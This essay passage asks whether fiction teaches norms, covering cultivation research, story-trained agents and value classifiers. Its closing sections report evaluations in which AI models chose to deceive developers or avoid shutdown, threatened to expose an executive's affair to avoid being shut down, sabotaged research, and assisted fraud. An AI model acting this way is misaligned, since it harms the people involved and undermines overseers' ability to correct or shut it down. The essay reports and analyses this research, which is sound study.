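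Gerbner thought television violence taught viewers who has power over whom, and didn't treat it as a bad estimate of the crime rate. His team therefore also recorded who hurt whom, and found that women, old people and members of minorities were more often on the losing side. This is a problem for a learner that takes a character's suffering as a sign of condemnation, as in the reading of the trickster tales. A character may come to harm because the story's makers disapproved of him, or because they thought of people like him as natural victims.

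His other project, cultivation analysis, tested whether viewers believed what they saw. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, it examines how much heavy exposure to television's most repetitive patterns shapes people's beliefs about the real world. In one comparison reported by A First Look, the website of a textbook on communication theory, heavy viewers thought 5% of society worked in law enforcement, while light viewers said 1%.

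The association between viewing and people's answers is small. Morgan and Shanahan pooled two decades of research and found a correlation of 0.09, so viewing accounts for less than 1% of the variation in answers. Averages that include newer studies remain close to 0.1. Even this may overstate the programmes' influence, because people in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reason to be afraid and to spend their evenings indoors watching television. When Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald compared areas of Toronto in 1979, the link between viewing and fear largely disappeared once they allowed for local crime. A similarly small correlation also appears outside scripted drama. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, found 0.123 across 66 samples of social media users.

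Fiction could mislead a value learner more than the small correlation among viewers suggests. Viewers saw thousands of murders and still believed that murder was rare, presumably because they also learned about the world from neighbours, newspapers and daily life. A program trained only on the scripts would have no other evidence to correct its estimate.

### Language models as coders

Hand coding is slow, which is why the Victorian project stopped at 435 characters. Language models can now annotate far more works. In *Quantifying and explaining the rise of fiction* (2025), Dubourg, Thouzeau and colleagues used automatic annotation to rate how far the characters, events and settings of more than 65,000 films and literary works, from over thirty countries and four thousand years, depart from reality. Stories have moved steadily further from reality over that time. The early *Epic of Gilgamesh*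 is set in Uruk, a real city, and its audience believed Gilgamesh had existed. A learner that tracked acts in stories over the centuries could therefore mistake a growing freedom to invent for a change in how people lived.

Extracting a story's moral is harder than rating its realism because readers often disagree about the moral, as they do with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Wu and Piper (2026) studied how language models handle such differences in *Lessons Without Borders?*. They machine-translated Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each summary, for a total of 588 human morals. Seven language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same task while playing a native speaker from the relevant country.

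People gave surprisingly different morals for the same story. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, morals written in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. The average was only 0.011 higher for people writing in the same language, a difference that just missed statistical significance. With three people per cell, the study could easily have missed subtler differences between countries. Even so, people from the same country agreed so little on a story's moral that the moral of one novel seems a poor guide to a nation's values.

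The two large models did well by the usual standard. The morals they wrote were closer to a given person's than another person's were, and in a survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones. But the models' answers varied much less from language to language than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

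Wu and Piper then had GPT-4o and Gemini label every moral with ten values that psychologists use to compare cultures. The models' own morals tended towards security and benevolence, which are common everywhere, and away from power, achievement and pleasure. Cross-cultural surveys suggest that cultures differ most in how much they endorse the less popular values, so a model that omits those will make societies look more alike than they are. GPT-4o labelled 35.9% of the human morals with none of the ten values, but only 2.6% of the models' morals, while Gemini's figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which model does the labelling.

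The study used Wikipedia summaries, so Wikipedia's contributors had already decided what was important in each novel. The researchers excluded about 12% of the morals collected from people because they looked machine-written, though the results held when they put those back. Both large models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may flatten less.

Checks against human judges can miss this flattening. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract a moral and a few keywords from individual news articles about AI. Human raters who did not know which model had produced the keywords judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. That is a reasonable check for obvious mistakes, but "justice" is relevant to most novels, so a model that answered "justice" every time would pass. A better check would measure whether the model's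 morals differ between communities by as much as people's do.

### Verdicts against counts

These studies suggest that which characters a community's stories present as admirable or blameworthy is better evidence of its norms than how often the stories depict particular acts. How tricksters fare in a community's stories is correlated with trust, and Victorian villains want what small egalitarian groups discourage. The murder rate on television, by contrast, is vastly higher than the real one.

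The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers used different measures. Gerbner's counts failed as a measure of conduct, which is different from measuring norms. The fates of tricksters matched surveys of trust moderately well, but trust is only related to the norm against cheating. People may trust their neighbours because the neighbours are honest, whatever anyone thinks of fraud in principle. Berezkin's catalogue would allow a cleaner test, which would compare both the number of trickster tales and the share in which the trickster suffers with answers to the same survey question about cheating.

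Counts were also accurate in some cases. The portrayal of men and women in folk tales, which is largely a matter of who does what, matched women's actual position. Counts are probably more accurate when the plot doesn't need the thing being counted. If an author chooses among possible stories, as in the model of noisy choice, she has to include a crime to have a detective, but she doesn't have to make a woman cook the detective's dinner. She is likely to fill in such details from what she and her audience take for granted. The childless heroines of Brazilian soap operas, where the count was badly wrong, are also consistent with this explanation.

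That leaves a moderate case for preferring verdicts to counts on violence, theft and deceit, where plots distort the counts most. The case doesn't extend to how strongly a community holds a norm, or to which of two norms takes priority when they conflict. In the folklore and Victorian studies, the verdicts came from modern readers, who could have supplied some of their own morality. A language model would be inclined to find benevolence in every community's tales. Where communities still tell the tales, a researcher could ask the listeners for their own verdicts, such as whether the trickster deserved what happened to him.

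## Programs built to learn norms from stories

Asking listeners for their verdicts is slow and has to be done one community at a time. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, hoped that a program could eventually learn a culture's values from its stories alone. In *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), an interview on the radio programme Science Friday, he imagined feeding in everything from novels to television. The host objected that anyone who learned about life from television would think it was all shooting, cops and robbers. Riedl replied that machine learning picks out what appears most often, which tends to be what a society cherishes. Gerbner's counts of television violence give reason to doubt that the most frequent content reflects what a society cherishes.

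The programs that Riedl and his colleagues built in the following years never read a culture's fiction. Developers no longer write special programs to extract norms from a few hundred stories, because a general language model learns a great deal about norms in pretraining. But the older programs are simple enough that we can see where people supplied the values, which is much harder to see in a language model.

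### Stories written to order

Riedl did not start with existing stories because, as he explained in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, people tell stories about unusual events and leave out what everybody knows. A news report of a bank robbery describes what made that robbery different from others, so a program could read a thousand reports without learning what most bank robberies have in common.

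He solved this by paying people to write simple stories. His earlier system, Scheherazade, collected short accounts of familiar situations, such as going to a restaurant, from many people online. According to *Choose Your Own Sociocultural Training Adventure* (2013), published by DARPA, the American military research agency that funded the system, Scheherazade could handle any topic on which people generally agree about the main events. Most subjects of novels don't meet that requirement.

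Quixote, which Riedl and Brent Harrison presented in 2016, used such stories to train an agent, meaning a program that acts in a simulated world. Harrison and Riedl (2016) describe the process in *Learning From Stories*:

1. Crowd workers each write an account of the same event, using simple sentences with one verb and no pronouns.
2. A program groups sentences with similar meanings and treats each group as one event. It discards sentences that fit no group.
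3. The program builds a plot graph, which records the orders in which events may happen. Some events must come before others, and some never occur in the same story. A robber may pull a gun or hand over a note, for instance, but not both.
4. The program expands the graph into a tree of all the stories it permits, and uses the tree to keep track of how far the agent has got.
5. The agent practises by trial and error. It gains points whenever an action moves one of the permitted stories forward, and loses a point for any other action.

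The first step produced simple stories with little literary quality. One of the sixty stories about a bank robbery includes the lines "John showed Sally his gun. John demanded the money." Riedl called the stories "very childlike" and said they were really procedures.

### The pharmacy and the bank

In the best-known demonstration, an agent has to fetch a strong drug from a pharmacy. If it earns points only for bringing the drug home, its best plan is to steal it, because stealing takes the fewest steps. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, instead rewarded the agent for following a plot graph in which a customer gets a prescription, withdraws money and pays. Events that appeared in more of the permitted stories earned more points.

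After 200,000 practice runs, the agent never stole anything, though it could have at several points. It went to a clinic for a prescription, collected money from the bank, bought the drug and took it home. If the first medical examination didn't lead to a prescription, it tried another doctor. If that failed too, it bought a weaker drug that needed no prescription.

For this experiment, however, Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand. The graph permitted 213 stories, none of which included a theft. The agent did not steal because the researchers had left theft out of the graph, so the experiment shows that a plot graph can control an agent, but not that people's stories contain the right values.

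Harrison and Riedl did use the crowd workers' stories in their other experiment, where the agent controlled all the characters in a simulated bank. When they rewarded it only for ending the scene, the police arrived at once and arrested John, the robber, before he had taken anything. When they rewarded it for following the stories, the characters acted out a robbery. They counted this as a success because they wanted believable characters for games. But the same method that led an agent to pay for its medicine also led one to carry out a bank robbery, because in both cases the plot graph described how people expected the event to go, whether or not that was lawful.

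Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), said that Quixote earns rewards for acting like a story's protagonist rather than its antagonist. The procedure has no step for distinguishing the two, and the main character of the robbery stories is the robber. A forum post about the research, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, quotes a more careful description from Riedl, who said that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating the stories it was given.

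Quixote had difficulty even following a story correctly. It matched the crowd workers' sentences to the 97 actions available in the bank by comparing their wording. When the researchers accepted looser matches, the agent found that having John show Sally his gun counted as many different plot events, including ones that had nothing to do with a gun. Riedl's group kept working on the idea, and *Story Shaping*, by Peng, Cui and colleagues, later used stories to teach agents human-like behaviour.

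### A comic with the answers included

The group next used *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip that has appeared for decades in *Highlights*, an American children's magazine. Each instalment shows two boys in the same situation. Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so each boy's name identifies his behaviour as good or bad.

For *Learning Norms from Stories*, Spencer Frazier and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from Goofus and Gallant comic strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They labelled everything Gallant did "normative", meaning in line with social expectations, and everything Goofus did "non-normative". They then trained several classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best classifier got 90.8% right, compared with 81.8% for twenty people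 who tried the same task.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on two collections of events from fiction for older audiences. The first came from *Plotto* (1928), a manual of ready-made plot events for authors by the pulp writer William Wallace Cook. In one event, a man learns that a friend has been accused of a crime and tries to prove the friend innocent. The second came from fans' plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*. Crowd workers labelled the events in both collections.

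| Events to classify | Score for always giving the commoner label | Best classifier trained only on the comic | Best classifier after further training on similar events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen sentences from *Goofus and Gallant* | about 51% | 90.8% | not applicable |
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction summaries | about 63% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

Frazier and colleagues did not publish the figures in the second column, but their other results imply them. These figures make the *Plotto* result much less impressive. About three-quarters of the *Plotto* events had the same label, so a program that ignored the text and always gave that label would have been as accurate as the best classifier trained on the comic. The classifier's answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the crowd workers' labels, so it was not guessing, but its 74.1% accuracy makes it sound more reliable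 than it was. The science fiction result is better evidence that something learned from the comic carried over.

The classifier that did best on *Plotto* scored only 65.0% on the science fiction, and the one that did best on the science fiction scored only 54.3% on *Plotto*. Without labels for a third kind of story, someone who wanted to judge it would not know which classifier to use.

The classifiers had at least learned to do more than recognise a cheerful tone. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) ran an ordinary program for detecting positive and negative sentiment on the comic's sentences. It classified 62.5% of them correctly, compared with 94.1% for their best classifier.

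### What the tests left out

*Plotto* contains 1,462 events. Frazier and colleagues removed those that expressed the overt racism and misogyny of 1928, which left 900. The removed events would have made the most informative test, though it is understandable that the researchers did not want to train a program on them. If the classifier had classified them as acceptable, we would know that lessons about sharing toys don't protect a program against the prejudices in an old book. Classifying them as unacceptable would have been real evidence in favor of learning norms from a comic.

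Riedl, one of the researchers, had earlier told a journalist that he was "very uncomfortable with curation". In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, he argued that whoever picks the stories claims to know better than society what is right, and that a system should be given all of a culture's stories, including those with antiheroes. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno told Vice that filtering was unavoidable. The treatment of *Plotto* supports Moreno, as does the choice of comic strips. Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 onwards because American manners had changed since the early ones.

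The second filter removed events that the labellers disagreed about. Five crowd workers labelled each event, and the researchers kept a *Plotto* event only if at least four agreed, which left 555. For science fiction they required all five to agree, which left 445 of 800 events. Training on clear cases makes sense, but a test limited to them doesn't show how a program would handle the others. The discarded events, about two in five, were those on which readers' values or interpretations differed, and a value learner would need the most help with them.

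The instructions were also a problem, because Frazier and colleagues told the crowd workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. Giving a kidney to a stranger is surprising and admirable, while lying about one's age on a dating site is neither. A label based on surprise is evidence of how people usually behave, but the researchers wanted to know how people are expected to behave. The workers may have partly ignored the instruction. For example, they labelled as non-normative an event in which a man deep in debt forges a friend's signature to avoid ruin, which is wrong but not very surprising. The labels therefore probably mix judgments about what is surprising with judgments about what is wrong, in unknown proportions.

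The twenty people who scored 81.8% on the comic followed the same protocol. The classifier's higher score doesn't mean that it understood good manners better than they did, because it was trained on almost seven hundred examples of how *Highlights* sorts behaviour, and the people may have been answering a different question.

For science fiction, the researchers also asked the workers to judge each event by the standards of its own universe, so that they would not mark down an action just because it involved a spaceship. But the instruction covers morals as well as technology. Readers in Liao and colleagues' study adjusted their moral judgments to the kind of story, and were more lenient toward the same sacrifice in an Aztec myth than in a police story. If a fictional empire approves of executing prisoners, a worker who followed the instruction would label an execution normative. A program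 trained on that label could not learn from it that the approval applies only within the story.

### Steering agents with the classifier

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the comic-trained classifier to guide agents' actions in three small text games they built. The agents earned points for a task, while the classifier scored a description of each possible action. In one game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. The superhero can do this quickly by beating an informant and shooting the robber, or more slowly by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. An agent that played only for points learned the quick way. Two agents whose points the researchers multiplied by the classifier's score almost always took the slow way.

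Those two agents did badly in a game set in a post office, where a clerk earns points for stamping forms and loses some by stopping to help people. They hardly ever helped anyone, because the task awards no points for helping and multiplying zero by a good score still gives zero. A third agent, which used the classifier to reorder its options before choosing, helped far more often but earned only about 40% of the best score on the task. The researchers could adjust how much influence the classifier had, but they couldn't learn from the comic or the classifier how many forms an agent should leave unstamped to help someone.

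The agents were also sensitive to wording. To avoid slanting the descriptions, the researchers had crowd workers write them, and used three for each action. An agent in the superhero game strongly preferred the peaceful route with two sets of descriptions, but mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third, although the actions were the same. On average across all the descriptions, the classifier rated walking north, south or west worse than beating the informant, which may be because some workers described walking in colourful language. The wording of a description can mislead an agent that relies on such a classifier, much as a novelist's wording can mislead human readers.

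### Agreeing on the verdict but not the reason

Knowing that Gallant was right is of limited use without knowing why. In one sentence from the comic, Gallant studies before he watches television. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues note that this fits both "be responsible" and "be compliant". An agent that learned responsibility and one that learned compliance would behave alike until someone in authority told them to do something irresponsible.

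People often disagree about which principle a strip teaches. For *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues collected 900 descriptions of the principle behind a panel from people who did not know which boy it showed. They dropped 128 because the annotators' verdicts conflicted with the comic's, and sorted the remaining principles into 13 categories. They then gave other people a written description of each scene and asked them to pick its category. People's first choice matched the reference answer only 13.9% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing and 32.3% for the best program. The human figure comes from one panel per principle, so a few poor examples could have lowered it considerably.

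In the 2025 study, three annotators labelled each of 400 panels using a fixed list of 27 principles. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.54, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call that moderate, but it is low for a comic whose only purpose is to teach children simple lessons, especially since the annotators had the pictures as well as the text.

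Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues considered these labels too scattered to train on and had GPT-4o choose the principles instead. They told it whether each action followed or broke a norm, so it only had to supply the reason. In a sample of 100 panels, human reviewers accepted at least one of its two suggestions 93% of the time and both 61% of the time. But accepting a reasonable suggestion is easier than arriving at the same one independently. The annotators who had disagreed might well have accepted one another's answers too. One model chose all the new labels, so their greater consistency doesn't show that people had come to agree about the lessons.

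### Fiction without labels

A didactic story such as a *Goofus and Gallant* strip is meant to demonstrate good behavior, and its makers want the lesson to be obvious. That makes it good evidence of what American adults at the time wanted children to think about chores and borrowed toys. Most fiction for adults has no character like Gallant, whose role is to show the right way to behave.

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck writes a letter that would return his friend Jim to slavery, then tears it up. He believes that this is wrong and that he will go to hell for it, but Twain expects readers to see that it is right. A program that based its labels on the narrator's judgment would label the act non-normative, and so would a crowd worker who judged it by the standards of Huck's world. A program that labeled everything protagonists do as normative would match most readers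 here, but it would also label a protagonist's bank robbery normative. The sentence "He tears up the letter" gives a classifier no evidence of whether the act is right. To label it correctly, someone has to have read the book and know that slavery is wrong.

Later projects mostly avoided this problem by having people write down the verdicts. Moral Stories, a dataset that Denis Emelin and colleagues released in 2020, contains 12,000 seven-sentence stories by crowd workers. Each states a norm, such as "You should return a jar of sugar once borrowed", and shows one action that follows it and one that does not, with the consequences of each. The workers started from the norm and invented a story to fit it. A program trained on the collection can learn how a norm applies to a situation, but it learns the norm from the sentence that states it.

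Two collections of text games record moral judgments separately from the stories. For Jiminy Cricket (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues labelled actions in 25 old adventure games as good or bad, noting whom they affected and how much. MACHIAVELLI (2023), by Alexander Pan and colleagues, covers 134 interactive stories in which the player chooses what the main character does. Its researchers defined the kinds of harm and deception to look for, and a language model labelled the scenes. Both projects needed these labels because the games' own scores and goals often reward bad behaviour. In *Zork*, for example, the player wins by looting an underground empire.

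## What language models absorb from fiction

Language models are trained on fiction without being told that it is fiction, who the hero is, or whether to trust the narrator. A model could learn from novels how a certain kind of character behaves, and it could also learn what the people who write and read novels care about. Experiments support the first possibility, mainly for AI characters. The second needs separate evidence, and there is much less of it.

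### How much fiction the models read

Novels have been in the training data since the first models of the current kind. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, describe how OpenAI trained the first GPT in 2018 on BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand novels that computer scientists had shared for several years. Google then trained BERT on BookCorpus and the English Wikipedia. The novels were commercial fiction of the early 2010s, with a lot of romance and fantasy. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent audited the collection in 2021 and found thousands of duplicate books and a heavy tilt towards romance. These models learned from very different fiction than the Henry James novels that Nussbaum hoped would teach readers moral perception.

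Later collections are larger and more varied. Roland and So cite the journalist Alex Reisner, who found in 2023 that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA were fiction, including novels by Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith. But books made up less than 5% of LLaMA's training text, so the fiction among them was probably only 1% or 2% of the total. Most of the rest came from web pages, which contain an unknown amount of fan fiction, amateur stories and plot summaries.

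Outsiders can't make even this rough estimate for the leading commercial models, because the developers describe their training data only in general terms. Someone who wants to know whether such a model learned its values from fiction therefore can't start by checking how much fiction it was trained on.

### What novels add to an encyclopedia

To measure the effect of fiction on a small model, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT on two billion words each. One version's training text was all Wikipedia, and the other's was three-quarters Wikipedia and one-quarter novels. BERT learns to predict hidden words from the words on either side, so the researchers compared how well the two versions did this.

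On unseen Wikipedia articles, the version trained only on Wikipedia correctly predicted 65% of the words, compared with 63% for the version whose training included fiction. On unseen novels, the Wikipedia-only version predicted 54% and the other version 66%. Even on Wikipedia, training on novels improved predictions for about two dozen words, including "she", "you", "know", "want", "could" and "would". These words help keep track of people in a text and describe what they want and what might happen.

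The researchers then looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had helped most. All fifty they examined had at least two characters, and nearly all came from a turning point in the plot. In one, from a romance by Christina Tetreault, an actress in a hospital bed tells the man she loves to go and rest. He clenches his jaw, and she sees that he wants to argue. To predict such a passage well, a model must have learned some regularities in how gestures relate to wishes and how wishes shape replies.

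This is the ordinary psychology that Russell hoped machines would get from novels. But the test measured only how well the model predicted other novels. Men in romances may clench their jaws much more often than real men do, and a model that learned this would score well on the test but be wrong about people. Roland and So did not compare the model's expectations with how real people behave, and they did not set out to measure values.

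### Training models on good and bad examples of AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that did measure behavior. The researchers tested whether models behave worse because they have read so much about misbehaving AIs. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and varied only the text about AI.

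The researchers tested the models with 4,174 short scenarios. In each one, they told the model that it was an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one acceptable and one they called misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own goals.

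The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI from that text, from technical articles to stories about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of each model's training data. The AIs chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the acceptable action in the other's.

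The researchers wrote about 2,800 documents to match each test question, so a good score on those questions might show only that the model remembered the answers. They therefore held back 1,503 textbook questions and wrote no documents for them.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual web text | 45% | 40% |
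| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| The usual text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| The usual text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the held-out questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over at all. Perhaps the model learned what AIs did in those particular scenarios without changing how it expected AIs to behave in general, or perhaps the ordinary web text already contained so many bad examples that more of them made little difference.

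Developers don't release models in this raw state, so Tice and colleagues also put all four through the same post-training, which included many examples of safe answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the model trained only on ordinary text. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

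The models are small by current standards, and choosing between two printed options is very different from running a company's email. Training was also too expensive to repeat, so the researchers don't know how much the results would vary by chance. A bigger limitation for the question of fiction is that the synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film summaries, and the blocked terms removed all kinds of writing about AI. The main results show that text about AI affects how a model plays the part of an AI, but not how much of the effect came from stories.

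### When the examples are only stories

Tice and colleagues tested stories on their own in a smaller experiment, reported in an appendix. For one set, they wrote a kindly AI into out-of-copyright novels. In their *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other set contained almost 29,000 new stories about a virtuous being named only by an invented symbol. The researchers added each set to a late stage of pretraining, where it made up one or two per cent of the text.

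Both sets of stories did much worse than the mixed documents at reducing misaligned choices. Tice and colleagues give several possible reasons. The mixed documents resembled the test, while the stories mostly took place in situations with little at stake. Most of the stories' text described scenery, plot and other people, and the AI was often a minor character. Models of this size may also be unable to generalize from Huck's helpful companion to an assistant that has to decide whether to deceive its developers.

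When the researchers told the model trained on the second set of stories that it was the being with the invented symbol, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. It seems to have learned something about how that being behaves but applied it mainly when asked to play that being, so a good character learned from fiction may not carry over to a model's other roles.

### A test that resembled a thriller

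Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more success with stories. Its researchers were trying to explain the results of a test they had published in 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the test put Claude in charge of the email at an invented company, where an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down. The emails included evidence that Kyle was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and models from three other companies did so in about 80%.

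In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in post-training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations, and hardly any showed an AI acting on its own with email and other tools. They think that in this unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the behaviour that pretraining had led it to expect from an AI. They suspect that most of those expectations came from science fiction.

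Their first piece of evidence comes from a similar test, in which the AI had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the prompt called the AI Claude, and much more often when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name. Safety training had apparently associated good behaviour with the character called Claude, and the association was weaker under a different name.

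The researchers then tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They used a language model to write 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was about blackmail or anything else in the tests. A pretrained model trained on the stories and then on ordinary conversations misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the conversations.

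A further experiment combined about 12,000 new stories with other documents about the constitution. In the stories, the narrator describes an AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries, copes with criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding them reduced misconduct on the tests, including blackmail, by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. With a large collection of documents and stories together, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

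Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which feature of the stories made them effective. They wrote the 12,000 stories to show what they call good mental health, but think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. Testing the same plots without the AI's thoughts, and with human characters instead of AIs, would help identify the feature. If stories about calm and honest people worked as well, the model would have learned something more general than how an AI behaves.

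### Reasons and actions

Other results in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that the narrator's account of the AI's thinking does matter. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about ten thousand examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in scenarios very like the tests, but its misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

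Conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma worked better still. Just three million tokens of them lowered the rate to about 1%, even though the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

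The annotators of *Goofus and Gallant* ran into a version of this problem, since an action without a reason fits several principles. A story can supply the reason because its narrator has access to the character's mind. Fiction is not the only way to supply it, however, and the advice contained no plot at all. (The rates for advice and for stories come from models with different amounts of earlier training, so the fall to 1% and the fall to 19% are not a direct comparison.)

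### Other explanations of the blackmail

When Anthropic announced these results, it said it believed that the blackmail came originally from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments show that good stories reduce the behaviour, but they don't establish that such text caused it, because a remedy can work without removing the cause.

The blog post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes this objection. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps to bring it about. In the discussion below the post, its author offers two other explanations for the same data. One is that the model had read many stories in which people blackmail each other, and continued this one in the same way, with itself as the resentful employee. The test encourages this continuation, since the affair's only purpose in the emails is to provide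 a means of blackmail. The other is that later training, in which models earn rewards for completing tasks, gave it a weak drive towards power. In either case, a large number of stories about good AIs could have overwhelmed the original cause.

Under the first alternative, the model could have learned blackmail from office thrillers rather than from stories about robots. If so, removing every robot story from the training data would not remove the behavior. The experiment with names can't settle the matter, because an AI with an unfamiliar name might fall back on either how science fiction portrays computers or how thrillers portray people.

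*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traces blackmail by Gemini to a different source. Part of Gemini's post-training consists of imitating answers written by an earlier model, called the teacher. For certain sets of questions, replacing the teacher's answers with those of another teacher removed the blackmail, but deleting the questions did not. The original teacher had apparently passed on the habit through answers that didn't obviously display it. This explains how Gemini acquired the habit but not where its teacher got it, which could still have been fiction.

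One reader of the blog post replied that the success of the good stories at least shows that expectations from pretraining can influence conduct after further training, which makes Anthropic's account plausible. Tice and colleagues provide somewhat stronger support because they removed the suspected cause. When they took most text about AI out of the training data, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. But they removed essays and research papers along with the science fiction, and they tested much smaller models with multiple-choice questions. To find out whether robot stories caused the blackmail, someone would have to remove only those stories from a capable model's training data and, in a separate test, remove only stories about human blackmailers.

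Anthropic's models have scored zero on the blackmail test since October 2025, according to The Next Web, which calls the company's explanation plausible but doubts that it is complete. Other misconduct has lasted longer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data in further tests. Stories about evil computers probably seldom involve mislabelling data, so they are unlikely to explain everything that goes wrong.

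### The case for better stories

In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026), Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, draws on Anthropic's results to argue that models need stories about robots that behave well. He thinks removing bad examples from a model's "imagination diet", his term for what a mind takes in, is not enough. He compares the present situation to bad parenting, because we choose stories for children that encourage kindness and courage but have given our models thousands of stories in which machines turn on their makers, from *The Terminator* to *Ex Machina*.

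Finn's main reason is that a list of values doesn't show how to apply them. A story can, for example, put a character in a situation where honesty has bad consequences and show what the character does. Finn recognises that nobody can write a story for every situation, but hopes that enough stories would add up to something like a conscience. He doesn't expect this to be easier with machines than with people.

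The experiments support part of this. Tice and colleagues improved their models much more by adding good examples than by removing discussion of AI. But most of their good examples were not bedtime stories, and the ones closest to Finn's idea, old novels with a kindly AI added, did badly. Anthropic's stories did better, perhaps because they focused on the AI and its reasons, or because the models were more capable.

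Better stories also have to be believable. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* supports leaving out stories about psychotic AIs and says that adding positive ones might help slightly, but expects many of them to be naive because it is hard to imagine a realistic future in which things go well with AI. Checking that a story looks wholesome is also not enough. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that fiction that passes a safety screen can still make a small model behave worse.

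A more basic objection is that curated stories teach the values of whoever curates them. Riedl worried about this when he argued for giving machines all of a culture's stories, and the objection is stronger when the curator also commissions the stories. Anthropic's stories came from a model instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use their method to give a model bad values, and they leave open which values are right. Parents choose their children's stories too, but children grow up among neighbours, teachers and friends whose parents chose differently, whereas one company's choice affects everyone who uses its model.

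A developer has to give its model some character, and stories about an honest AI seem a harmless way to do it. But the developer has already decided what the model's values should be, and the stories are useless as evidence of what people value. A model told to write about an AI that follows the constitution will present honesty as admirable whether or not most people admire it, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the punishment of kidnappers under the Production Code.

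### How an AI behaves and what people want

A model can learn both how characters behave and what people value from the same story, and the two lessons can conflict. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL discovers that the astronauts are planning to disconnect it and kills all but one of the crew. If a model learns from the film how AIs behave, it will expect them to kill in order to survive. If it learns what the audience values, it will conclude that people don't want computers to kill them, since otherwise the film wouldn't be frightening. The film is therefore quite good evidence of what people want from a computer, even though HAL is a terrible example to follow.

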